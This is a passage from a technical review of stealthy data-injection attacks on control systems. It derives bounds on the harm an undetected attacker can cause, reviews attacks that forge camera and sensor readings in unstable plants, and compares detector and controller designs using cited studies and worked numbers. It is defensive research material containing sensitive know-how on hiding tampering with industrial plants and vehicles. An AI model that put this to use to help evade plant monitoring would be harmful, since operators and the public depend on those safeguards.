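A single tank with one sensor has no invariant zeros, so without noise the operator would notice any tampering with the inflow. With noise, an attacker can make small changes that look like ordinary fluctuations. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) worked out how much harm an attacker can do this way in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*.

The attacker in the model replaces the commands $u_k$ with others. In a real attack of this type in January 2000, someone took over the controllers of sewage valves in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and a million litres of sewage flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. The model's attacker knows the matrices, the noise distributions and the operator's commands, and may also see the state or past readings, but can't foresee the noise.

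Consider detectors that catch the attack with a fixed probability. The attack has stealth level $e$ if none of them can have a false alarm probability that falls faster than about $\exp(-ek)$ as the number of readings $k$ grows. A smaller $e$ means a better-hidden attack. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, the fastest exponential rate at which the false alarm probability can fall is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the attacked readings from normal ones, per reading.

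Bai and colleagues measure harm by the mean squared error of the predicted readings, in units of the normal residual variance. For a system with $N$ outputs, meaning separately measured quantities, an attack with stealth level $e$ adds at most

$$N\left[d\!\left(\frac eN\right)-1\right],\qquad\text{where } d(x)\ge1\text{ solves } d=2x+1+\ln d.$$

The proof is simplest for one output, which the same researchers treated earlier in *Security in Stochastic Control Systems*. Let $r$ be the average squared residual under attack, divided by its normal value $\sigma_z^2$. Among all sequences of residuals with a given $r$, the hardest to tell from normal ones is a sequence of independent, normally distributed values with mean zero and constant variance $r\sigma_z^2$. Any correlation between residuals, or any other shape of distribution, only adds evidence. The divergence between the two normal distributions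 is $\tfrac12(r-1-\ln r)$, so

$$\tfrac12\,(r-1-\ln r)\le e,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r\le d(e).$$

The bound on the residual also limits the estimation error. The residual is the sum of the prediction error and new sensor noise. The attacker can't foresee this noise, so the two variances add, and the noise contributes the same amount as before. The increase in the squared residual, at most $(d(e)-1)\,\sigma_z^2$, therefore comes entirely from the squared prediction error.

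The table gives the bound for one output. The last column applies it to the single tank, whose mean squared error is 1 without an attack.

| Stealth level $e$ | Readings per tenfold drop in false alarms | Added error (normalised) | Mean squared error in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,303 | 0.065 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.21 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.77 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 8.0 |

For small $e$, write $d=1+a$. Then $\ln d\approx a-a^2/2$, and the equation for $d$ gives $a^2/2\approx2e$, or

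$$a\approx2\sqrt e.$$

For small $e$, the bound grows roughly with the square root of $e$, so an attack that takes 100 times as many readings to expose still does about a tenth of the harm. The bound becomes roughly proportional to $e$ when $e$ is large.

A simple detector may hardly react to the worst attack at $e=0.01$. For example, a chi-squared test set to raise an alarm on 1% of normal residuals raises one on only 1.9% of attacked residuals.

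With more outputs, the attacker can spread the changes more thinly. At $e=0.1$, the bound on the total added error rises from 0.77 for one output to 6.5 for 100 outputs, although the average per output falls to 0.065.

Some attack reaches the bound whenever the system is right-invertible, meaning that suitable commands can produce any desired sequence of outputs. This requires at least as many independent commands as outputs. In such a system, an attacker who knows the operator's commands can do the most harm without seeing the state or the readings. In an example with two commands and three outputs, the best attack that Bai and colleagues tried came fairly close to the bound but didn't reach it.

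### Perfect stealth

If $e=0$, then $d=1$ and the bound on the added error is zero, so a perfectly stealthy attacker does no harm. In the noiseless tank example, by contrast, such an attacker could raise both levels without limit.

The difference comes from the assumption that the system has no invariant zeros. Any effect the attack has on the predicted readings is added to noise that the attacker can't foresee, so it makes the residuals larger on average. An attack that leaves the distribution of the residuals unchanged therefore can't affect the predicted readings. Without invariant zeros, such an attack can't push the state away from the estimate either.

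In the two-tank system, the attacker can move the state without changing the sensor's readings, with or without noise. The formula would still hold, but it would be useless because it counts only errors in the predicted readings. The filter would keep predicting the difference between the levels correctly while both tanks overflowed.

Systems without invariant zeros can have a milder form of this problem. If the sensor reports $cx$ instead of $x$, an added error of $a\sigma_z^2$ in the predicted reading corresponds to $a\sigma_z^2/c^2$ in the state, which is large when the sensor barely responds to the state. Whether an estimation error causes damage also depends on the state of the system. For example, an error of two centimetres in the estimated level of a tank matters when the tank is almost full but not when it is half empty.

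### Conditions on the attacker and the noise

The bound applies only to attacks on the commands. An attacker who can also forge the sensor readings can remove every trace of the false commands from those readings. Anand and colleagues note that such covert attacks are provably undetectable if the attacker knows the system exactly. In that case, requiring the attack to stay undetected does not limit the harm it can do.

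The operator also has to know the noise distribution. The worst attack at $e=0.01$ looks exactly like residuals with 21% more variance, so an operator who doesn't know the normal variance that precisely can't tell the attack from an ordinary increase in noise. The theorem doesn't cover cameras and learned models, because their errors follow no known distribution.

The definition of stealth has a gap as well. Bai and colleagues state that stealth level $e$ limits the divergence to $e$ per reading, but their proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. An attacker who does nothing with probability 90% and otherwise attacks without restraint is a counterexample. A detector that raises an alarm on 95% of this attacker's series must also raise one on at least 94% of normal series. The attack therefore meets the definition for every $e$, although its average harm has no limit. The bound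 holds for ergodic attacks, whose long-run averages are the same in every run, and for any other attack whose divergence is at most $e$ per reading.

Finally, $e$ describes only the long run. For a limited number of readings, Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use two standard inequalities. If $D$ is the total divergence over the whole period, every detector satisfies

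$$P(\text{false alarm})+P(\text{miss})\ \ge\ \max\!\Big(1-\sqrt{D/2},\ \tfrac12e^{-D}\Big).$$

At $e=0.01$, the total after 50 readings is $D=0.5$, and the two error probabilities still add up to at least 50%. Guessing gives 100%.

Because of the square root, an attacker can also add more total error by spreading the attack over more readings. Suppose the attacker keeps the total divergence at or below 0.5. The added squared errors can then sum to about 11 in normalised units over 50 readings and about 101 over 5,000, with the same lower bound on the detector's errors. The error at any one time is much smaller over the longer period, so this helps an attacker who wants to waste fuel or steal water slowly but not one who needs a single large deviation.

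### Other measures of harm

The limit depends on what counts as harm. In *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, Fang and Zhu (2020) measure harm as the mean squared difference between the attacked state and the state the plant would have had without the attack, regardless of what the filter estimates. They study a stable system with one state and an attack signal that is independent of the plant's own signals. They use the power spectrum of the output, which describes how strongly the output fluctuates at each frequency, to derive the smallest possible divergence per reading for a given amount of harm. Attacks are hardest to detect at the frequencies where the output already fluctuates most.

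In a slow process, an undetected attacker can displace the state far more than they can increase the estimation error. Suppose an uncontrolled plant keeps 90% of its deviation from one step to the next and has almost no sensor noise. At $e=0.0001$, the added estimation error is at most 0.02 times the residual variance. By Fang and Zhu's formula, the mean-square displacement of the state can reach about 0.34 times the residual variance, which is 17 times as much. The filter tracks most of this displacement, so a controller could correct it, but the operator would mistake it for a natural fluctuation.

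### Continuous time and nonlinear systems

Patil and colleagues extend the trade-off to nonlinear systems in continuous time, in which the detector can observe the random disturbance itself. The attacker adds a drift $\theta_t$ to this disturbance over a period $T$, and the total divergence is

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^T\|\theta_t\|^2\,dt.$$

The expected energy of the drift alone therefore determines how detectable the attack is, however complicated the plant. The harm that a given energy can do also depends on the plant, and usually only a simulation can estimate it, but it can be calculated exactly in a linear case. If a state $x$ follows $dx=-x\,dt+dw$, where $w$ is standard Brownian motion, and the divergence may grow by at most 0.01 per unit of time, the attacker can raise the long-run variance of the state by at most 22%. For a small limit $e$ on the divergence's growth rate,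 the largest relative increase in variance is again about $2\sqrt e$.

Patil and colleagues also show that, in continuous time, a detector can identify any change in the intensity of the noise with certainty. Even a very short stretch of a continuous path contains arbitrarily many independent increments, so the detector can measure the intensity exactly. But in discrete time, the most harmful attack on the Kalman filter looks exactly like stronger noise. Real sensors take a limited number of readings per second, so their operators can't count on detecting a change in intensity with certainty.

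*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, May 2026) covers continuous-time linear systems whose state the operator can't see directly. Zhou and Hu measure stealth by the likelihood of the whole path of residuals over a limited period, and they let the attacker alter both the state and the sensor readings. An observer who knew about the attack could estimate the state as precisely as without it. The attack harms the operator by biasing the estimate, and the evidence against the attacker depends on how much of this bias shows up in the readings after the attacker has altered them. If the forged part of the readings cancels the effect of the bias, no evidence builds up, however far the state moves. A limit on the likelihood therefore caps the harm only if there are some readings that the attacker can't alter.

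## Do the limits change when a control system relies on cameras and learned models?

In perception-based control, a camera or laser scanner does some of the work of conventional sensors. In a lane-keeping system, for instance, a neural network uses each camera image to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and an ordinary controller uses the estimate to steer. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns the images directly into steering commands. The bound on harm for linear systems does not apply to either design.

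*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies an attacker who can replace both the images and the conventional sensor readings. A false image may differ from the true one in every pixel, so this attacker has no budget in the earlier sense and is limited only by the risk of detection.

### Stealth against every detector

In their definition, an attack is stealthy at level $e$ if every detector's false-alarm and miss probabilities always add up to at least $1-e$. Guessing gives a sum of 1, so a detector can improve on guessing by at most $e$. At $e=0.1$, a detector with a 1% false-alarm probability catches the attack at most 11% of the time.

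This condition is the same as a limit on total variation distance. Let $P$ be the distribution of the whole series of readings in normal operation and $Q$ the distribution under attack. If a detector raises an alarm for the series in a set $A$, its false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to

$$P(A)+1-Q(A)=1-[Q(A)-P(A)]\ \ge\ 1-TV(P,Q).$$

The best choice of $A$ makes this an equality, so an attack is stealthy at level $e$ exactly when the total variation distance never exceeds $e$, however long the series gets.

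Total variation distance is hard to compute for long series, so Khazraei and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to bound it:

$$TV(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-\exp(-D(Q\|P))}.$$

It is then enough to keep the total divergence below $-\ln(1-e^2)$, which is 0.01 for $e=0.1$. (Pinsker's inequality shows that 0.02 is also low enough.)

The definition that Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta used for linear systems limits only the divergence per reading. If that limit is 0.01, an attack could add 0.01 of divergence with every reading, and a patient detector would eventually expose it. An attack that meets the newer definition can stay hidden indefinitely. The newer definition also limits the error probabilities directly, which avoids relying on divergence. As Patil and colleagues point out, divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

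### Unlimited harm from a small deception

Suppose a plant's deviation from its set point grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it. A controller with accurate readings halves the deviation at every step, while random disturbances with variance 1 add new deviations. An attacker forges readings for a plant whose state differs from the real one by 0.1 when the attack begins. The controller responds to the forged readings, which include the effect of the real disturbances, so the reported state then behaves exactly like that of a plant that isn't under attack. The only evidence of the attack is the initial jump of 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of one disturbance. The total variation distance between the readings with and without the attack is at most 0.04, so any detector's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities must add up to at least 96%.

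But nothing corrects the gap between the reported state and the real one, and it grows by 10% per step, passing 10 after 49 steps. If the gap starts at 0.01 instead, the distance is at most 0.004 and the gap passes 10 after 73 steps. Making the attack harder to detect therefore only delays the harm.

This example has no camera or neural network. The limit on harm disappears because the attacker controls the readings and the plant is unstable without correct feedback. Instability is common in practice. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) mention in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that designers sometimes make aircraft unstable on purpose so that they respond more easily.

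The result extends to nonlinear plants. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, assume that small differences in the state shrink exponentially with the controller running and grow without limit when it is absent. An attacker who controls all the sensors and knows the exact state can then do any amount of harm at any stealth level above zero. They note that the attack requires some noise in the system, because otherwise even the smallest jump in the readings would contradict the model.

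### Conditions for a hidden attack on perception

The 2022 theorems for perception-based control allow an attacker who knows the state only approximately. In general terms, they require that

- the plant moves arbitrarily far from its operating point without correct feedback, even if small disturbances act on it,
- the controller brings the plant back exponentially fast from nearby states,
- the attacker's errors about the state are small compared with the controller's speed of correction,
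- the dynamics and the controller's response don't curve too sharply.

The attacker must know the plant's dynamics and how its conventional sensors respond to the state, but doesn't need to know the perception network or the strength of the noise. If the plant is linear, the attacker doesn't need an estimate of the current state either. If it is nonlinear, an attacker without that estimate must meet stricter conditions to do more harm. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model.

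The theorems also assume that the attacker can supply exactly the image the camera would take if the vehicle were in the reported state. Khazraei and colleagues prove that such images exist but do not show that an attacker could compute them in time. The detectors in their model receive the network's estimate instead of the pixels, so a detector that examines the image might flag an imperfect forgery.

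Khazraei and colleagues conclude that a system is more exposed the faster its plant diverges without control and the faster its controller brings it back. The example confirms the effect of divergence, since a gap that grew by 50% per step would pass 10 after 12 steps instead of 49. The controller's speed matters when the attacker has an imperfect estimate of a nonlinear plant. Such an attacker leaves some evidence at every step, but less while the controller holds the reported state close to the operating point. For a linear plant, the controller's speed makes no difference, because the first jump is still the only evidence. The published bound for linear plants does depend on the controller's speed, but it is loose. The bound also grows with the perception network's error, which led Khazraei and colleagues to suggest that a less accurate network makes a system more resilient. This isn't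 true in their own model, because an exact forgery causes the same network errors as a genuine image.

### Simulated pendulums, cars and drones

In one of two case studies, a controller trained by reinforcement learning balanced a pendulum using camera images and a speed sensor. Under attack, the rod fell within 3.5 seconds. The residual stayed at its normal level when the attacker's estimate of the state was off by at most 0.05, and was higher when the estimate could be off by as much as 0.5.

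The other study simulated a lane-keeping car at 25 metres per second. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, raised no more alarms on average during the attack than before it. Khazraei's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), plots the same experiment and shows the car roughly three metres from the lane centre after 30 seconds. However, the linear model of the car gives only about 0.75 metres with the starting error stated in the text. These tests cover only two detectors, so the claim about all detectors depends on the theorem.

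The thesis also tests an attacker who doesn't meet the assumptions. In a simulated drone landing, the attacker altered the images but not the other sensors, so the readings contradicted each other. At a 1% false alarm rate, a standard detector caught the attack 1% of the time when the false position was off by 0.2 metres, 79% of the time at 0.4 metres and always at 0.6 metres. A learned detector caught it 5%, 42% and 100% of the time. When the attacker altered all the sensors consistently in a tracking task, the drone strayed up to three metres before its target left the camera's view, and both detectors' alarm rates stayed near 1%. That comparison used only ten runs.

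An inaccurate model also makes the attack easier to detect. When the attacker used a linear approximation of a pole balanced on a cart, the alarm rate had risen to almost ten times its normal level by the time the pole leaned 23 degrees. A large initial jump had a similar effect. In the landing task, making the jump ten times larger raised the detection rates from about 1% to 55% for the standard detector and 79% for the learned one.

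### Plants that limit the harm

All these theorems give sufficient conditions for a harmful hidden attack, so a system that fails the conditions may still be vulnerable. Many systems that use cameras don't meet them. Khazraei and colleagues remark that a plant that is stable without its controller can be secure, but they omit the proof.

Khazraei proves a version of this in the thesis. Suppose that the effects of past disturbances die out in both the plant and the controller, and that the controller discards any reading too far from its expected value. False readings can then change the commands by only a limited amount, which limits how far they can displace the plant. For example, if a linear plant keeps 90% of its deviation from one step to the next and the false readings can change each command's effect by at most 0.5, the displacement can't exceed $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. This limit holds even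 for attacks that set off alarms. However, the proof assumes that the attack doesn't change the expected readings, which may be false if they come from a filter that has already processed forged data.

Some plants neither diverge nor recover by themselves. A car with a slight heading error, for example, drifts sideways at a steady rate because its position adds up its past motion. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that in such systems the total deviation can be arbitrarily large even if the residual looks normal at every step. The proof covers only checks on individual residuals, so a detector that combines many of them may still expose the attack. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) finds a related weakness in control loops with integrators, which are components that add up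 their input over time. For a certain class of controllers, a false signal can grow without limit while the commands stay within a fixed distance of normal. This result is also limited to one kind of detector, which compares the commands with their usual course.

In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the operator uses both a model-based detector and a general-purpose forecasting network that uses only past readings. The network detected attacks designed to escape the model-based detector, but the attacker didn't know that the network existed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems about all detectors.

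### Filters tuned for the lowest error

A camera's errors also change without an attacker, for instance when it starts to rain. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a linear filter tuned for the lowest error is more sensitive to such a change than some less accurate filters.

Take a plant with a single state $x$ that keeps a share $a$ of its value at each step and receives random disturbances of variance $q$. The camera and its network report $x$ with noise of variance $r$. As in the Kalman filter, a fixed gain $K$ sets how strongly the residual corrects the prediction:

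$$\hat x_{t+1}=a\hat x_t+K\,(y_{t+1}-a\hat x_t).$$

In the long run, its mean squared error is

$$E(K)=\frac{(1-K)^2q+K^2r}{1-a^2(1-K)^2}.$$

The error increases linearly with the noise variance $r$. The slope, $K^2/(1-a^2(1-K)^2)$, is the filter's sensitivity. The values in the table are for $a=0.9$ and $q=1$.

| Gain | Sensitivity | Error at noise variance 1 | Error at noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
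| 0.597 (best for variance 1) | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.21 |
| 0.395 (best for variance 3) | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Lowering the gain from 0.597 to 0.45 raises the ordinary error by 12% and cuts the sensitivity by 35%. The lower gain is better once the noise variance exceeds about 1.5.

The theorem covers any number of states and sensors. Among fixed-gain linear filters whose error is at most a given limit, the lowest possible sensitivity strictly decreases as the limit rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores the sensors. Unlike the classifier version, this trade-off has no exceptions within the theorem's setting.

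Dividing the paper's formula for the best gain by its trade-off parameter shows that each of the least sensitive filters is the Kalman filter for a noisier sensor. The gain of 0.45, for example, is the Kalman gain for a noise variance of 2.2. The designer therefore makes the trade-off by choosing which noise level to prepare for.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that located itself by camera. At the expected noise variance of 0.1, the vehicle followed its path better with the Kalman filter than with a robust filter. When the variance rose to 2.5, it did better with the robust filter, which by the same formula is the Kalman filter for a variance of about 3.4. They also took camera errors in clear and rainy weather from a driving simulator. Although these errors weren't normally distributed, the most accurate of six filters still had the largest relative increase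 in error.

Sensitivity in this sense measures the average effect of stronger noise. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure the effect of one image altered in the worst possible way. If an attacker adds a constant 1 to every reading in the scalar example, the estimate ends up off by 0.94 on average with a gain of 0.597 and by 0.89 with a gain of 0.45. The robust filter offers almost no protection against this attack.

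Two filters lie outside the theorem because they don't apply a fixed gain to every residual. One of the filters in *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) estimates the noise variance as it runs, and its test included a jump in that variance from 0.1 to 2.5 and back. It doesn't need a noise level set in advance, but faster adaptation makes its variance estimate less steady when the noise isn't changing. The filter in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) limits the influence of unusually large residuals and needs about as much computation as an ordinary Kalman filter. This helps against occasional wild readings, but a forged offset small enough to pass for noise still gets through.

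## How should detectors for cyber-physical systems be designed, given these limits?

A useful goal for a designer is to limit the worst harm an undetected attacker can do, without raising more false alarms than the operators can handle. No detector can catch every attack, because some will always look like noise.

### The false-alarm budget

A detector that checks one reading a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 86 false alarms a day. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, only about one alarm in 31,500 is genuine, and the operators will soon stop responding. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires a rate of no more than one in 2.6 million readings.

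Suppose the residuals are normally distributed, and the detector raises an alarm whenever a residual is farther from zero than some threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations, and one false alarm a month needs about 5.1. The lower false-alarm rate therefore widens the range of residuals an attacker can cause without being detected by about 54%.

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 standard deviations narrows that range by only a fifth but raises false alarms from 1.5 to 164 a month.

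### Scoring a detector by undetected harm

Researchers usually compare detectors by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for a fixed set of attacks. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) points out that this comparison fails when the attacker knows the detector and adapts to stay below its threshold, because the detection rate is then zero at every threshold. The paper instead scores a detector by the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, and plots this against the expected time between false alarms.

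This measure favours detectors that remember past residuals. The one Urbina and colleagues tested keeps a running sum,

$$S_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-b\big),$$

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Here $r_k$ is the residual, and the allowance $b$ is slightly larger than the average size of a residual in normal operation, so the sum normally stays near zero. An attacker can use up the threshold once. After that, the residual can't exceed $b$ on average without setting off an alarm. Anand and colleagues list a version with separate sums for positive and negative residuals. Ordinary noise largely cancels out in these sums, so the allowance can be smaller.

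The table compares four detectors, each allowed one false alarm a month. The calculations assume one reading a second, independent normal residuals, and a detector that predicts each reading from the previous one, so hidden errors add up. All values are approximate and in standard deviations of the residual.

| Detector | Threshold | Largest hidden error after a minute | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
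| No memory | 5.1 | 304 | 18,300 |
| One sum, $b=1$ | 13 | 73 | 3,600 |
| Separate sums, $b=0.5$ | 14 | 44 | 1,800 |
| Separate sums, $b=0.1$ | 57 | 63 | 420 |

Adding memory to a detector reduces the error an attacker can hide far more than any practical change of threshold could. The best allowance depends on how quickly the process can do damage. An allowance of 0.5 works better against a one-minute attack, and 0.1 works better against an hour-long one.

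### Experiments on water plants and a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues tested detectors in a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research. A simple model with a running sum caught every attack they first tried, while the detector without memory missed an attack on a pump. They then assumed an attacker who adapts to the detector. This attacker could lower the water's pH undetected to below 5, which damages the filter membranes and pipes. This took less than three minutes against a detector with a linear model and more than five against one with a detailed nonlinear model.

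In one of the plant's tanks, an attacker had to hide a rise of 0.3 metres to cause an overflow. Detectors without memory prevented this only at thresholds so low that they raised many false alarms. The running sum prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average comes from eight hours of attack-free data, so it is based on only about three alarms. Confirming a rate of one a month would take a much longer record.

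The researchers also recorded the network traffic of a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. Memory again reduced the deviation an attacker could hide. A model that predicts one signal using another, closely correlated one also reduced this deviation, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

The choice of model mattered even more in a simulation of frequency control in a power grid. A detector that used both control commands and past readings limited the frequency deviation about ten times as well as one that used only past readings. A controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz during an undetected attack on the actuators, though the temporary deviation could be large. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The integral term brought no lasting benefit against forged sensor readings,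 and several such controllers running in parallel can make a grid unstable.

The attacks in these experiments do as much damage as possible at each step, which isn't always the most damaging strategy over a longer period. The measured harm is therefore a lower limit on the damage an undetected attacker could do.

### Shrinking the set of reachable states

A designer can get an upper limit by computing a region that contains every state an undetected attacker can cause. The exact region is usually too complicated to compute, so researchers enclose it in an ellipsoid and choose the design that makes the ellipsoid smallest.

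Feng, Lan and Shang (2025), in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply this to a detector whose designer doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances. The distribution matters a great deal for rare events. If residuals follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations produces about 65 false alarms a day instead of one a month. Feng and colleagues therefore require the false-alarm limit to hold for every distribution close to the recorded data. In simplified form, their problem is

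$$\min_{P,\,M}\ -\ln\det M\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
\Pr_{\mathcal D}(\text{false alarm})\le\alpha\ \text{ for every }\mathcal D\text{ with }W(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})\le\theta,\\
x^\top Mx\le 1\ \text{ for every reachable state } x.
\end{cases}$$

The matrix $P$ determines how the detector weights its residuals. The matrix $M$ describes the ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks as $-\ln\det M$ falls. $\hat{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of the recorded disturbances, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The second condition covers all disturbances except a small share of extreme ones.

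The design was tested on a simulated system of three connected tanks with Laplace disturbances, using 200 recorded samples. With a target false-alarm rate of 3%, the actual rate was 1.26%, compared with 9.02% for a standard detector designed for normally distributed noise. With a target of 20%, the rates were 16.6% and 26.3%. The system takes a reading every five seconds, so even a 1.26% rate produces 218 false alarms a day.

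This method cannot meet much lower targets for the false alarm rate $\alpha$ unless $\theta$ is far smaller. A distribution within distance $\theta$ of the data can differ from it by shifting a share $\alpha$ of the probability by $\theta/\alpha$, so when $\alpha$ is very small, the alarm boundary must lie at least $\theta/\alpha$ from every recorded disturbance. With the paper's $\theta$ of 0.0029 and a target of one false alarm a month, this distance is about 15,000 standard deviations of the disturbance.

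Feng and colleagues don't compare the size of their ellipsoid with another detector's, so they measured an improvement in false alarms but not in harm. Their ellipsoid also leaves out attacks that don't affect the residual. Such attacks exist in the test system, where the attacker can alter all three sensors and both pumps.

Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave the detector alone and redesign the controller. A controller has an internal memory $\rho$, such as the sum of past errors. They replace it with $\rho+Fy$, where $y$ is the vector of sensor readings, and adjust the rest of the controller to match. For suitable matrices $F$, the new controller behaves exactly like the old one when there is no noise and no attack, but it responds differently to false readings. They then solve

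$$\min_{F,\,Y}\ \operatorname{tr}Y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \zeta^\top Y^{-1}\zeta\le1\ \text{ for every reachable } \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ combines the states of the plant and the controller. The trace of $Y$ is the sum of the squared half-axes of the ellipsoid.

The redesign works only if the plant's dynamics link some of its sensor readings, such as the levels of an upper tank and the lower tank it drains into. The test was a simulation of four tanks and two pumps, with a level sensor in every tank. The original controller used only the sensors in the two lower tanks, 1 and 2.

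| Sensors under attack | $\operatorname{tr}Y$, original controller | $\operatorname{tr}Y$, redesigned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 |

The measure falls by 11% when sensor 1 is under attack and by 16% when all four sensors are. It is a sum of squared half-axes, so the typical half-axis shrinks by only about 6% and 8%, respectively. The measure also includes the controller's memory, so the tank levels themselves may improve by more or less than this. In a simulated attack on sensor 1, the levels in tanks 1 and 4 strayed less with the new controller, while those in tanks 2 and 3 strayed slightly more.

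The table may be more useful for deciding which sensors to protect. An attack on sensor 1 can do a lot of harm, while an attack on sensor 4 can do almost none because the original controller ignores that sensor. Securing sensor 1 would therefore help far more than improving the controller by 11%.

### Making the attacker learn the plant

The designs so far assume an attacker who knows the plant exactly. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study one who has to learn it. Their simplest plant has a single state,

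$$x_{k+1}=a\,x_k+u_k+w_k,$$

with normal noise $w_k$ of variance $\sigma^2$. The operator knows $a$. The attacker doesn't, but can see and replace all readings and commands. After watching $L$ readings, the attacker estimates $a$ as $\hat a$ and begins to send the controller readings from an imitation plant that uses $\hat a$.

The error in $\hat a$ can expose the attack. If the forged readings have a mean square of $v$, the average squared residual approaches $\sigma^2+(\hat a-a)^2v$ instead of $\sigma^2$. A detector that tolerates a difference of $\eta$ from $\sigma^2$ therefore misses the attack in the long run if the attacker's error $|\hat a-a|$ is less than $w=\sqrt{\eta/v}$.

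Khojasteh and colleagues bound the probability of deception from both sides. An attacker who uses least squares, the standard method of estimation, succeeds with probability at least

$$1-\frac{2}{(1+\eta/v)^{L/2}}.$$

If $a$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, the probability for any learning method is at most

$$\frac{I+1}{\log_2(R/w)},$$

where $I$ is the number of bits of information about $a$ that the attacker gets from the readings and commands.

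With values from one of the paper's examples, $\eta/v=0.11$ and $R=0.9$, the first formula guarantees the attacker a success rate of at least 98.9% after 100 readings. At one reading a second, the plant stays secret for less than two minutes. The second formula is much too loose to reassure an operator here. It caps the success rate of an attacker who has learned nothing at 69%, although the best guess without any information succeeds only 37% of the time.

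A stricter detector forces the attacker to learn for longer, but it also needs more data. Cutting the tolerance $\eta$ to a hundredth of its value makes the learning time in the first formula nearly a hundred times as long. The detector then needs about 10,000 times as many readings to measure the variance precisely enough for that tolerance.

### Adding a signal to the commands

Khojasteh and colleagues propose slowing the attacker's learning by adding a signal to the commands. This signal differs from a secret test signal, which would not work here because the attacker sees the commands. In simulations with $a=1$ and noise of variance 1, random signals of variance 9 and 16 lowered the attacker's success rate.

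These signals worsen control, as measured by the mean square of the state plus that of the command. In this example, that sum is 2 without a signal, 29 with the weaker signal and 50 with the stronger one.

It isn't clear that such a signal slows learning, and Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed it up. When the readings have mean square $v$, the squared error of a least-squares estimate is about $\sigma^2/(Lv)$, so a signal that makes the readings larger also makes the estimate more accurate. But larger readings also magnify whatever error remains. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this magnification to explain the signal's benefit in their simulations. If the signal is equally strong before and after the takeover, the two effects roughly cancel, and the extra variance in the residuals is about $\sigma^2/L$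 regardless of the signal's strength. By this estimate, a signal of constant strength gives the operator little advantage over a least-squares attacker, and the gain in the simulations needs another explanation.

The 2018 paper also proves that some signals lower the upper bound on deception. These signals must keep the state closer to zero on average, so that the readings contain less information about $a$. However, the paper calculates its example of such a signal from $a$. An attacker who knows the formula and sees the commands could work out $a$, and the theorem rules out commands that reveal $a$ in this way.

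Rangi and colleagues calculate how strong the commands must be for the detector to meet a deadline. Suppose the detector must expose the attacker within $D$ readings on average, with an error probability of about $e\ln(1/e)$. For small $e$, and if the commands are at least as strong as the forged readings, the mean squared command must be at least about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/e)}{(\hat a-a)^2D}.$$

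With $\sigma=1$, $e=0.001$, an attacker's error of 0.1 and a deadline of 100 readings, the required mean square is about 14. If the attacker learns for four times as long, the error halves and the requirement rises to about 55.

The same paper proves that the time an attacker needs for learning is proportional to how long the attack must stay hidden. An operator who quickly removes intruders from the network therefore limits how long their attacks can stay hidden. In plants with several states, a controller can also avoid commands that reveal all of the dynamics, so the attacker cannot learn some parts of the plant.

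### When to give up some accuracy

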